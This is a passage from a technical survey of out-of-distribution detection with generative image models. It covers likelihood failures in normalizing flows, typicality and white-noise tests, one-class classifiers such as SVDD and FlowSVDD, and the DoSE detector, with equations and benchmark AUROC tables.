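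Kim and Yoon conclude from this that entropy, more than content, governs the flow's likelihood. That is fair as a conclusion about flows, but it doesn't explain where the detector gets its information. In the noise-only variant, the image affects the result only through $\lambda$, which sets the noise level. The flow assigns lower likelihood to stronger noise, so its likelihood is a noisy measure of $\lambda$. Because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, even a flow that recovered $\lambda$ perfectly would only match the AUROC of $\lambda$ itself.

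The paper does make the comparison with $\lambda$ alone, and the results support this argument. The noise-only variant never beats $\lambda$. SPEM does no better than $\lambda$ on nine of the ten pairs, and on the tenth, SVHN against CIFAR-100, it is ahead by only 0.0003. Kim and Yoon say they do not claim to surpass $\lambda$. On these pairs, then, the detection comes from the pretrained network, and a user could drop the flow and lose almost nothing.

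They argue that the flow could still help when the similarity is less informative. To test this, they replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that had a mean of 0.65 for ID images and 0.60 for OOD images, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. These numbers alone give an AUROC of about 0.76, and SPEM reached between 0.785 and 0.819. The flow did contribute here, but all three tests used SVHN as the ID data, where the plain likelihood already scores at least 0.995, so adding the noise made a nearly perfect detector much worse. A test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data would have been more informative, because the flow's own ranking is wrong for that pair.

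Another experiment used the real similarities, with MNIST digits as ID data and 15 kinds of corrupted digits as OOD data. SPEM's largest advantage over $\lambda$ was on changes in brightness, with an AUROC of 0.992 compared with 0.983. It did worse than $\lambda$ on resized digits, at 0.768 compared with 0.788. Both scored about 0.62 on rotated digits.

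## Can a test for typicality or white noise replace the likelihood?

A test for typicality or white noise can replace the likelihood in the best-known cases where the likelihood fails. Such tests detect house numbers among photographs far more reliably than the likelihood does. But each test detects only the deviation it measures, and some OOD images don't show that deviation.

The tests all rely on the fact that a well-fitted flow turns ID images into latent vectors that follow a standard normal distribution. The latent vector of a familiar 32-by-32 colour image should therefore look like white noise, with 3,072 values drawn independently from the same bell curve. An unfamiliar image may produce a vector whose norm is too small, or one in which the outlines of the image are still visible. Each image supplies thousands of values, so a detector can apply statistical tests to a single image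 that normally need a large sample.

### Distance from the average log-likelihood

The typicality test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* uses only the log-likelihood, so it works with any density model. For a group of $M$ inputs, the statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. The test flags the group if $\hat\epsilon$ is too large, so an unusually high likelihood counts against it as much as an unusually low one. With $M=1$ it becomes a test for single images.

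To set the threshold, the researchers drew 50 groups of size $M$ from 5,000 held-out ID images, computed $\hat\epsilon$ for each, and took the 99th percentile. The 99th percentile of only 50 values is close to the largest value, so we should expect 2 or 3% false alarms instead of 1%. The measured rates ranged from 0 to 5%.

The test flagged these shares of OOD groups:

| Model and training data | OOD data | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
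|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test detects OOD data more reliably in larger groups of images because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose OOD images have log-likelihoods one standard deviation above the ID average, with the same spread, and the threshold allows 5% false alarms. The test detects only 17% of single OOD images. The average over 25 images varies a fifth as much, so the same shift is five standard deviations of the average, and the test detects over 99% of OOD groups.

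If two datasets have equal average likelihoods, the test cannot tell them apart at any group size. This happened with PixelCNN on NotMNIST, where the two likelihood distributions matched almost exactly. A VAE trained on the same clothing images flagged 99% of NotMNIST pairs, so the overlap depends on the model as well as the data. For a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 as a whole was closer to the training average than CelebA's test set was. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 groups, even with 150 images in each.

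Under a perfect model, this occurs when the entropy of the OOD data, $H(Q)$, is lower than that of the ID data, $H(P)$, by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. By the identity from the entropy argument, the average negative log-likelihood of the OOD data is $H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which then equals $H(P)$, the value the test compares it with.

Suppose the ID data are standard normal in every dimension, and the OOD data are normal with mean 0.866 and variance 0.25. The average squared value of the OOD data is $0.866^2 + 0.25 = 1$, the same as for the ID data, so the average log-likelihoods are equal even though every coordinate has shifted. The standard deviation of the OOD log-likelihoods is about 0.66 times that of the ID ones, so ID inputs tend to lie further from the average log-likelihood. In 3,072 dimensions, a test that scores single inputs by this distance has an AUROC of about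 0.37, which is worse than chance.

Such an overlap is easy to create with real images. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) doubled the contrast of SVHN images. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihoods of the altered images coincided with those of CIFAR-10 images, and the typicality test could no longer separate the two datasets.

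For flows, one can instead test the length of the latent vector, since a standard normal vector in $D$ dimensions has a length near $\sqrt D$. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs* also reports results for this test. With the Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged 96% of pairs of NotMNIST images but no groups of MNIST digits, even groups of 25.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed that a latent vector of typical length can still produce an unfamiliar image. They trained a Glow model with a 768-dimensional latent vector on FashionMNIST, mapped OOD images to latent vectors, and rescaled each vector to the typical length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. When they ran the model in reverse, the resulting images resembled the originals. The direction of the vector therefore held most of what made the images unfamiliar, and a test of length ignores direction.

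### Group tests that use more than the likelihood

Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of latent vectors. An invertible map leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions unchanged, so if OOD images differ greatly from ID images, their latent vectors differ just as much. If the ID latent vectors are also close to standard normal, the OOD ones should be far from it. This divergence doesn't in general satisfy the triangle inequality that would justify the last step, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove a weaker version for normal distributions.

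In practice, they fit a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the latent vectors of a group and compute its divergence from the standard normal:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma + \mu^\top\mu - D - \ln\det\Sigma\right).$$

In the two-bell-curve example, the first three terms cancel, as they do in the typicality test. The last term is $-\tfrac12\ln 0.25 = 0.693$ nats per dimension, so this test easily detects the OOD data.

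They report AUROCs near 1 for almost all the group problems they tried, including those with images of altered contrast. But such an estimate requires a large group, because with 3,072 dimensions and no more than 3,072 images, the fitted covariance has determinant zero and the formula gives infinity. They also split the latent vector into smaller sets of values, which improves the group test and extends it to single images.

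Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, use a layer that many networks already contain. Batch normalization rescales each feature to a standard mean and variance. During training, it computes these statistics from the current batch, but afterwards it normally uses stored averages from the training data. Song and colleagues went back to batch statistics at test time and measured the following bits per dimension with Real NVP:

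| Training data | Test images | Stored statistics | Batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

A plausible reason is that features vary less across smooth images. Normalizing with stored statistics keeps that variation small, which produces small latent values and a high likelihood, while normalizing with batch statistics rescales it to the usual size.

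Song and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable flow, but their example contains a mistake. The flow's only layer shifts one variable by $\gamma$ times the normalised value of the other, and they take $\gamma = 1$ to be the maximum likelihood value. A layer that only shifts has no volume term to raise the likelihood of larger latent values, so maximum likelihood would set $\gamma$ to 0, and the two kinds of statistics would then give the same result. The measurements on images don't depend on this example.

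Their detection score is the change in an image's log-likelihood when the share of test images in its batch rises from 10% to 90%, with training images making up the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.97 in 15 of 16 tests. In one of these, with FashionMNIST as ID data and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) as OOD data, the AUROC was 0.47 for the plain likelihood and 1.00 for the new score.

This is group detection, even though every image gets its own score. In the experiments, an OOD image shared its batch with others from the same OOD dataset. A lone house number among photographs would barely change the batch statistics. Enough house numbers to change the statistics would also distort how the photographs in the batch are normalised, so the detector might flag the photographs too.

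The August 2026 paper *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a different kind of model. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over many variables by multiplying and averaging simpler ones, so each node in the network represents a distribution over some of the variables. The method collects the likelihoods at selected nodes in a vector $L(x)$ and measures

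$$\Delta = \left\|\mathbb{E}_P[L(x)] - \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(x_t)\right\|$$

for a batch of $T$ inputs. A shift in a few variables can affect the nodes that cover them even if the likelihood of the whole input hardly changes, and those nodes also indicate where the shift occurred. On tabular data and MNIST, the paper reports better batch detection than with the likelihood or typicality.

The circuit's structure allows the mean and covariance of $L(x)$ under the model to be computed exactly, so a formula gives an approximate threshold without held-out data. However, this calibrates the test to the model instead of the data. The threshold shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$ as the batch size $T$ grows, while any error in the circuit's averages stays the same size, so a large enough batch of ordinary inputs will exceed the threshold.

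A similar mismatch appeared in the typicality test when $\hat H$ was estimated from images generated by Glow instead of from training images. The test then flagged no NotMNIST groups, even with 25 images in each.

The circuit method also works only on discrete data. Its distance is a pseudo-metric, so two different distributions can be at distance zero if every selected node has the same average under both.

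### White noise in the prediction errors

Wang and colleagues return to single images. They argue that fully independent latent values are too much to expect from an imperfect model trained on limited data, so they test for a weaker property, the absence of correlation. The prediction errors of an autoregressive model give the standardised residuals

$$R_t = \frac{x_t - \mathbb{E}[x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}]}{\sigma_t},$$

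where $\sigma_t$ is the usual size of the error at position $t$. If the predictions are correct, the residuals of ID images are uncorrelated, because anything the earlier values could contribute to the next prediction is already in it. The method needs only the predicted mean, which is easier to estimate than a full density.

The Box–Pierce statistic, which comes from the study of time series, adds up the squared correlations:

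$$Q = d\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^2.$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image and $\hat\rho_l$ is the estimated correlation between residuals $l$ places apart. A large $Q$ suggests that the image is out-of-distribution.

Wang and colleagues use only distances that correspond to moving straight down the image. With three colour values per pixel and 32 pixels per row, the pixel below is 96 places further on, so they use the twelve multiples of 96 up to 1,200. They reason that other distances would mostly add noise, because the structure left in an unfamiliar natural image runs along rows and columns.

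For independent normal residuals, $Q$ then averages about 12 with a standard deviation of 4.9. A correlation of 0.1 at one distance adds $3{,}072 \times 0.1^2 \approx 31$, or more than six standard deviations, so even weak patterns are detectable in a single image. The residuals of real ID images have some correlation, so the threshold still has to be set from ID data.

They compared the test with three others: the plain likelihood, its distance from the ID median (a single-image typicality test), and the complexity correction. The first four columns show results from deep autoregressive models, and the last shows results from a linear model, which predicts each pixel value as a weighted sum of earlier ones.

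| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | White noise | White noise, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
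| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

The white noise test is the only one of the four deep-model tests that never scores below 0.6, though it isn't the best in every row. More surprisingly, the linear model beats the deep one on five of the six pairs, even though it captures only the means and covariances of pixel values.

The linear model is equivalent to one large normal distribution, and its likelihood shows the same inversion as a deep network's, with an AUROC of 0.02 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. So the inversion doesn't require a neural network. The linear white noise test succeeds, which means these datasets differ in simple pixel correlations. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

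Wang and colleagues designed two harder benchmarks to reduce such differences. The first used CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, after removing the vehicles and all animals except insects from CIFAR-100. The white noise test's score fell to 0.58 with the deep autoregressive model and 0.60 with the linear one. It reached 0.84 when they fitted the linear model to a VAE's reconstruction errors on the images.

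For the second, they used a generative adversarial network to make ID images that blend two kinds of object, such as an elephant and a magpie. The OOD data were unblended examples of each kind. On this pair, with the same VAE, the white noise test scored 0.76, compared with 0.85 for the likelihood and 0.93 for the complexity correction. They conclude that unsupervised detectors may have to be designed for each problem, using prior knowledge of likely OOD inputs.

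### Signal in the Noise

The white noise test doesn't check whether the values are normally distributed. A vector of 3,072 random signs, each +1 or −1, has no correlations on average and has exactly the typical length of 55.4, but its histogram is clearly not normal. *The Signal in the Noise*, by Bomatter and colleagues, tests the latent vector of a continuous flow for both correlations and normality.

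The method obtains this vector by running the flow backwards from the image, without computing the likelihood. The first statistic, known as Anderson–Darling, passes each latent value through the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and sorts the results, $u_1 \le \cdots \le u_D$. For true noise they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the statistic measures the departure from that:

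$$S_{\mathrm{AD}} = -D - \frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}(2i-1)\,\ln\bigl[u_i\,(1-u_{D+1-i})\bigr].$$

It is large if the values have the wrong mean, spread or shape, and the logarithms make it especially sensitive to the tails.

The second statistic detects patterns. A Fourier transform splits the vector into frequencies, and the power spectrum gives the strength of each. The statistic is the standard deviation of these strengths divided by their mean:

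$$S_{\mathrm{CV}} = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{PSD}}}{\mu_{\mathrm{PSD}}}.$$

In white noise, the power at each frequency follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the ratio of the two is about 1. A pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies, which raises the ratio. In the extreme case, a constant vector has all its power at one frequency, and the ratio is $\sqrt{3071} \approx 55$.

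Since the statistics have different scales, the method replaces each with its quantile among held-out ID images and takes the larger one:

$$S = \max\bigl(\hat F_{\mathrm{AD}}(S_{\mathrm{AD}}),\ \hat F_{\mathrm{CV}}(S_{\mathrm{CV}})\bigr).$$

An image at the 60th percentile for the first statistic and the 98th for the second gets a score of 0.98.

A threshold of 0.95 would produce more than 5% false alarms, because either of an ID image's two statistics can exceed it. If the statistics were independent, the rate would be $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use half of the held-out images to compute the quantiles and the other half to set the threshold for the maximum. This works even if the statistics are correlated.

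They also prove a bound. With $n$ held-out images and a target rate $\alpha$, the false alarm rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac1n\ln\frac4\delta} + \sqrt{\frac1n\ln\frac2\delta}.$$

With 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 19.6%. The guarantee is loose at this sample size, but the measured rates on CIFAR-10 test images were close to the targets. This kind of control is possible with any detection score.

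The researchers trained one flow on each of three datasets. The typicality column uses the single-image test, and DoSE is a detector that flags rare values of several model statistics. The AUROCs were:

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
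| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

Signal in the Noise has the highest AUROC on five of the six pairs and is nearly perfect on the sixth. Its weakest result is on faces with the CIFAR-10 model. Typicality falls below chance on that pair because the faces have likelihoods closer to the CIFAR-10 average than many CIFAR-10 images do. In the test against SVHN, the images typicality ranked as most suspicious were mostly CIFAR-10 photographs with constant backgrounds, which have unusually high likelihoods.

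The researchers also tested the CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption. These are some of the AUROCs, with all levels of severity pooled:

| Corruption | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
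| Changed contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

DoSE does better on seven of the 19 corruptions, so the advantage comes mostly from avoiding very poor results. The two statistics complement each other here because the Anderson–Darling statistic is more sensitive to changes in brightness, while the spectrum is much better at detecting motion blur.

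The flow leaves large areas of constant background visible in the latent vectors, even for photographs from CIFAR-10 itself, and the Anderson–Darling statistic then flags those images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the flow's U-Net architecture is the cause. Calibration controls the overall false alarm rate, but images with plain backgrounds still account for a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

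### Does preserving probability guarantee detection?

Bomatter and colleagues justify their method by arguing that a flow preserves probability, so images with little probability under the ID distribution can't correspond to typical noise. The premise is true for sets, because if a set of images has probability $10^{-300}$, so does the set of their latent vectors. But any single point has probability zero, whether it is familiar or not, and an improbable set of latent vectors can consist entirely of vectors that pass a given test.

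For example, consider eight noise values in the order

$$0.8,\ 0.3,\ -1.2,\ -0.1,\ 1.5,\ 0.1,\ -0.9,\ -0.6.$$

Their squares add up to 5.61 and the products of neighbours to 0.45, so the correlation between neighbours is about $0.45/5.61 = 0.08$. Sorting the values from smallest to largest doesn't change their histogram or the sum of their squares, so the vector's length and its density under the standard normal also stay the same. But the products of neighbours now add up to 3.14, which gives a correlation of 0.56. With 3,072 values, the correlation after sorting would be above 0.99.

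A typicality test on the latent vector can't distinguish the sorted vector from the original. Neither can the Anderson–Darling statistic, because calculating it involves sorting the values. The power spectrum easily detects the difference, which is a good reason to combine the two statistics, but neither would detect a slightly changed version of the example.

Instead of sorting each noise vector, we can rearrange its values so that their ranks follow one scrambled order, chosen in advance and used for every vector. For nearly any such order, neighbouring values are again almost uncorrelated, so the rearranged vectors typically pass both tests. Yet a random noise vector has its values in that exact order with probability $1/3072!$, or about one in $10^{9381}$.

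This disproves the guarantee but matters little in practice. The sorted values of a large normal sample are nearly the same every time, so these vectors would all produce roughly the same image. That image would probably look like an ordinary ID image, and a user might not want to flag it.

Rotations are a more serious problem. Rotating every latent vector of a perfect flow in the same way gives another perfect flow. It still maps ID images to standard normal noise, and it gives every image the same density as before, because rotation changes neither lengths nor volumes. But the rotation can change the outcome of both tests. Suppose the original flow maps an unfamiliar image to a vector with one value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else. The Anderson–Darling statistic flags this vector. After a random rotation, the vector will almost certainly look like white noise.

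So even a perfect fit doesn't determine which images the method detects. This agrees with the proof by Zhang and colleagues that no detection score beats chance against every possible OOD distribution.

To analyze missed detections, Bomatter and colleagues must also make an assumption about OOD data. They assume that its latent vectors are ordinary noise multiplied by a constant. (Their density for this case uses the length of the image where it should use the length of the latent vector.) Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the spectrum ratio, so in this case only the Anderson–Darling statistic can detect OOD data.

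The good results on real images must therefore come from how trained networks arrange the latent space. In the researchers' examples, OOD images flagged by the spectrum have checkerboard patterns in their latent vectors, and plain backgrounds leave flat patches. Kirichenko and colleagues had also found the edges of images in the latent vectors of a coupling flow. Networks that process images locally seem to leave recognisable structure in the latent vectors of unfamiliar images. The training objective doesn't require this structure, so a flow with a different architecture could fit the data equally well and still miss these OOD images.

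## What does a one-class classifier add to a generative model?

A one-class classifier can flag an image whose log-likelihood looks ordinary but whose latent and volume terms are unusual. It learns a boundary around normal data without estimating the density everywhere inside. Some researchers combine it with a generative model by training a flow to pack the data into a small region. Others train the generative model as usual, compute several statistics from it, and fit the classifier to those. The published gains on the image pairs where the likelihood fails come from the second approach.

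### Enclosing the data in a sphere

Ruff and colleagues trace one-class methods to Vladimir Vapnik's principle that, when data is limited, one should avoid solving a harder problem as a step toward the problem of interest. Here the harder problem is estimating a density, which provides a boundary for every possible threshold when a detector needs only one.

Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest sphere around the training data, with centre $c$ and radius $R$, but lets some points fall outside:

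$$\min_{R,c}\ R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\ \|x_i - c\|^2 - R^2\bigr).$$

Points inside the sphere add nothing to the objective. The setting $\nu$, between 0 and 1, limits how many points end up outside. Suppose there are 1,000 training points and $\nu = 0.05$. Raising $R^2$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the penalty by one fiftieth of that amount for each point outside. If more than 50 points are outside, a larger sphere lowers the objective, so the best sphere leaves out at most 5% of the training data. This makes $\nu$ roughly the false alarm rate.

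The $R^2$ term is a proxy for missed anomalies. Ruff and colleagues derive it by assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over the input space, as Bishop does for his density threshold.

Few datasets are spherical, so SVDD normally uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel $k(x,x') = \exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$ is near 1 for nearby points and near 0 for distant ones. It acts as an inner product $\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$ in a much larger feature space, where a sphere can correspond to a curved or disconnected region of the original space.

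The one-class support vector machine (SVM) uses a plane instead, and pushes it as far from the origin of the feature space as the data allows:

$$\min_{w,\rho}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\ \rho - \langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle\bigr).$$

A one-class SVM flags $x$ if $\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle < \rho$, where $\phi$ is the kernel's feature map and $w$ and $\rho$ are learned from the training data. With a Gaussian kernel, it is equivalent to support vector data description (SVDD). Both methods score a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors, which are the training points on or outside the boundary.

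Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network $\phi_W$ and trains the network along with the sphere. Its simpler version drops the radius and minimises the average of $\|\phi_W(x_i)-c\|^2$. The network can bring this to zero by returning $c$ for every input, but then every input gets the same score. If the last layer has a bias (a constant added to its output), the network can do this by setting all the weights to zero and the bias to $c$.

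Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, list the usual precautions against collapse. The designer removes all bias terms, avoids activation functions with an upper or lower limit (a unit stuck at its limit acts like a bias), and picks a $c$ that the network doesn't output when its weights are zero. They object that networks without biases may learn worse features, and propose adding a penalty to the loss instead. One version makes the network predict random labels, redrawn at every step, from its features. The other penalizes the network when the features in a batch vary less than some threshold.

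### Replacing the network with a flow

A flow is invertible, so it can't send two inputs to the same point. It could still shrink all of them towards $c$. Sendera, Śmieja and colleagues (2020), in *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection*, rule that out with FlowSVDD, which uses a flow whose Jacobian determinant $w$ is the same everywhere. They divide the output by $w^{1/D}$, which leaves a map that preserves volume, and minimise

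$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\Bigl(0,\ \bigl\|f(x_i)/w^{1/D} - c\bigr\|^2 - R^2\Bigr).$$

If a two-dimensional flow divides both coordinates by 10, then $w = 0.01$ and $w^{1/2} = 0.1$. The correction multiplies the coordinates by 10, which cancels the shrinking. With this correction, the accepted region in the input space has the same volume as the sphere, so a smaller sphere means a tighter boundary.

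This protection applies to regions, but a training set is a finite number of points. Two coupling layers that only shift can gather nearly any two-dimensional training set into a tiny ball. The first layer uses each point's first coordinate to shift its second coordinate to a tiny value unique to that point. The second layer uses that value to shift the first coordinate to zero. $R$ is now close to zero, but so is the area of the accepted region, and the detector rejects almost every new input. The collapse seen in Deep SVDD is thus replaced by severe overfitting, which held-out ID data would reveal at once.

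FlowSVDD is also closer to maximum likelihood than it looks. Take a constant-volume flow with a standard normal latent distribution, write $a = w^{1/D}$, and let $S$ be the average squared length of the rescaled outputs $f(x_i)/a$. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is

$$-\tfrac12 a^2 S + D\ln a,$$

which is largest at $a^2 = D/S$, where it equals $-\tfrac{D}{2}\ln S$ plus a constant. Maximum likelihood therefore minimises $S$, the average squared distance from the centre, just as the simple version of Deep SVDD does. FlowSVDD differs in ignoring points that are already inside the sphere. Nalisnick and colleagues' constant-volume Glow had the same kind of detection score and still preferred house numbers to photographs, so there is little reason to expect the one-class objective to cure the inversion. Sendera and colleagues didn't test pairs of that kind.

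In their experiments, the flow did better than an ordinary network. On Thyroid, a table of patient records, FlowSVDD had an AUROC of 0.980 and Deep SVDD 0.749. FlowSVDD also ranked well above Deep SVDD on MNIST and FashionMNIST, where they treated each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. They report these results as ranks, which don't show the size of the differences. The results against density estimation are weaker. These were measured by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. A likelihood-based competitor scored slightly higher than FlowSVDD on Thyroid, 0.731 to 0.710, and clearly higher on KDDCUP, a set of network connection records, 0.962 to 0.903.

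OneFlow, a related method by largely the same researchers, directly minimises the radius that encloses a chosen share of the data, so only points near the boundary influence training.

### When two terms cancel

The second approach starts from the fact that a flow's log-likelihood is a sum. Suppose that on ID images the latent term averages −4,360 nats with a standard deviation of 40, and the volume term averages −3,100 with a standard deviation of 30. If they vary independently, the log-likelihood averages −7,460 with a standard deviation of 50. Now an image arrives with a very low latent term and a very high volume term:

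| Statistic | ID average | Image | Standard deviations from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent term | −4,360 | −4,520 | −4.0 |
| Volume term | −3,100 | −2,940 | +5.3 |
| Log-likelihood | −7,460 | −7,460 | 0 |

A likelihood threshold and the typicality test both accept this image, and the typicality test gives it the most typical score possible. A detector that checks the two terms separately flags the image on either term alone.

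Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 photographs total log-likelihoods that overlapped with those of the faces. The photographs were visibly shifted from the faces, however, in a plot of the latent term against the volume term. Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed the overlap to the generative models themselves. Morningstar and colleagues argue that it comes at least partly from adding the two terms together, since each is informative.

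The DoSE detector has two versions. For Glow, both use the log-likelihood, the latent term and the volume term. The first version fits a kernel density estimate (KDE) to each statistic by placing a small bell curve on every training value and averaging the curves. It then adds up the three log-densities. With normal curves in place of the KDEs, the image in the example would lose $\tfrac12 \cdot 4^2 = 8$ nats for the latent term and about 14 for the volume term, for a total of about 22. ID images lose 1.5 nats on average.

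The other version fits a one-class SVM to all the statistics together, after whitening them (rescaling them to unit variance and removing their correlations). It can detect unusual combinations of values that the separate KDEs miss. Suppose the two terms have a correlation of 0.9 on ID images, and a new image is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one and 1.5 below on the other. Neither value is unusual alone. If the terms have equal variance, their sum is not unusual either, but their difference is 6.7 standard deviations from its mean.

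With Glow, the AUROCs were:

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, KDE | DoSE, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |

The cancellation argument predicts the improvement on CelebA against CIFAR-10. DoSE also does nearly as well as the likelihood on pairs where the likelihood already worked, whereas the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction failed badly on some such pairs in Kim and Yoon's tests. On CIFAR-100, however, DoSE is barely better than chance.

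For VAEs, DoSE uses five statistics. Three are the entropy of the encoder's distribution over latent vectors, its cross-entropy with the prior, and its divergence from the prior. The other two are the reconstruction term and a 16-sample estimate of the log-likelihood. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the KDE version reached 0.998, but this VAE's likelihood alone scored 0.931, so there was no inversion to correct. On MNIST digits against their own mirror images, DoSE scored 0.760 or 0.812, below the likelihood's 0.839.

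DoSE works well with Glow but not with every flow. On Bomatter and colleagues' continuous flow, it was much weaker at detecting SVHN and did worse than chance on CelebA.

### Combining p-values

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, object that a KDE adds a setting and ignores something the designer often knows, namely which direction is suspicious. They use two statistics for which large values always count against the input. One is the typicality statistic. The other is Rao's score statistic,

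$$\nabla_\theta \ell^\top I^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the new data and $I$ is the Fisher information matrix. It has the same form as the gradient score of Choi, Yoon and colleagues, and Bergamin and colleagues approximate the matrix by a diagonal one or simply the identity.

In a standard normal model whose only parameter is its mean, the typicality test and the score test miss different anomalies. If a group consists of 25 copies of one ordinary noise vector, every length is typical, so the typicality test does not flag it, but the score statistic is 25 times its usual value. If the group consists of 25 copies of the origin, the score statistic is zero, but the typicality test flags it. For a single input, both statistics depend only on its length in this model, so any gain on single images has to come from the far richer gradient of a neural network.

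To put the statistics on one scale, the method converts each to a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a value at least as large. Fisher's method then computes $-2\sum_j \ln p_j$. For two independent tests, this amounts to a combined p-value of

$$p_1p_2\,(1 - \ln p_1p_2).$$

If two tests are independent, two p-values of 0.06, neither below the customary 0.05, combine to 0.024. But if the tests always agreed, the second would add no evidence, and the combined p-value should still be 0.06. Independence is a strong assumption for two statistics of the same model, so the threshold should be set using combined scores on held-out data.

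### Statistics from the encoder and decoder

Terms can also cancel in a VAE, since an image may be easy to reconstruct but have an unusual latent vector, or the reverse. The likelihood path method (LPath), from *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024), therefore keeps three numbers separate: the reconstruction error, the length of the mean latent vector, and the length of the vector of latent standard deviations. A second-stage detector then combines them with either COPOD, which uses how far out in the tail each value lies, or the Mahalanobis distance from the training average.

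They argue that using too few statistics loses information and using too many overwhelms the second stage. They therefore keep the quantities that define the encoder's and decoder's distributions and reduce each to its length, which gives the second stage only three values. A variant takes one of these, the reconstruction error, from a VAE with one or two latent dimensions and the other two from a VAE with around 1,000.

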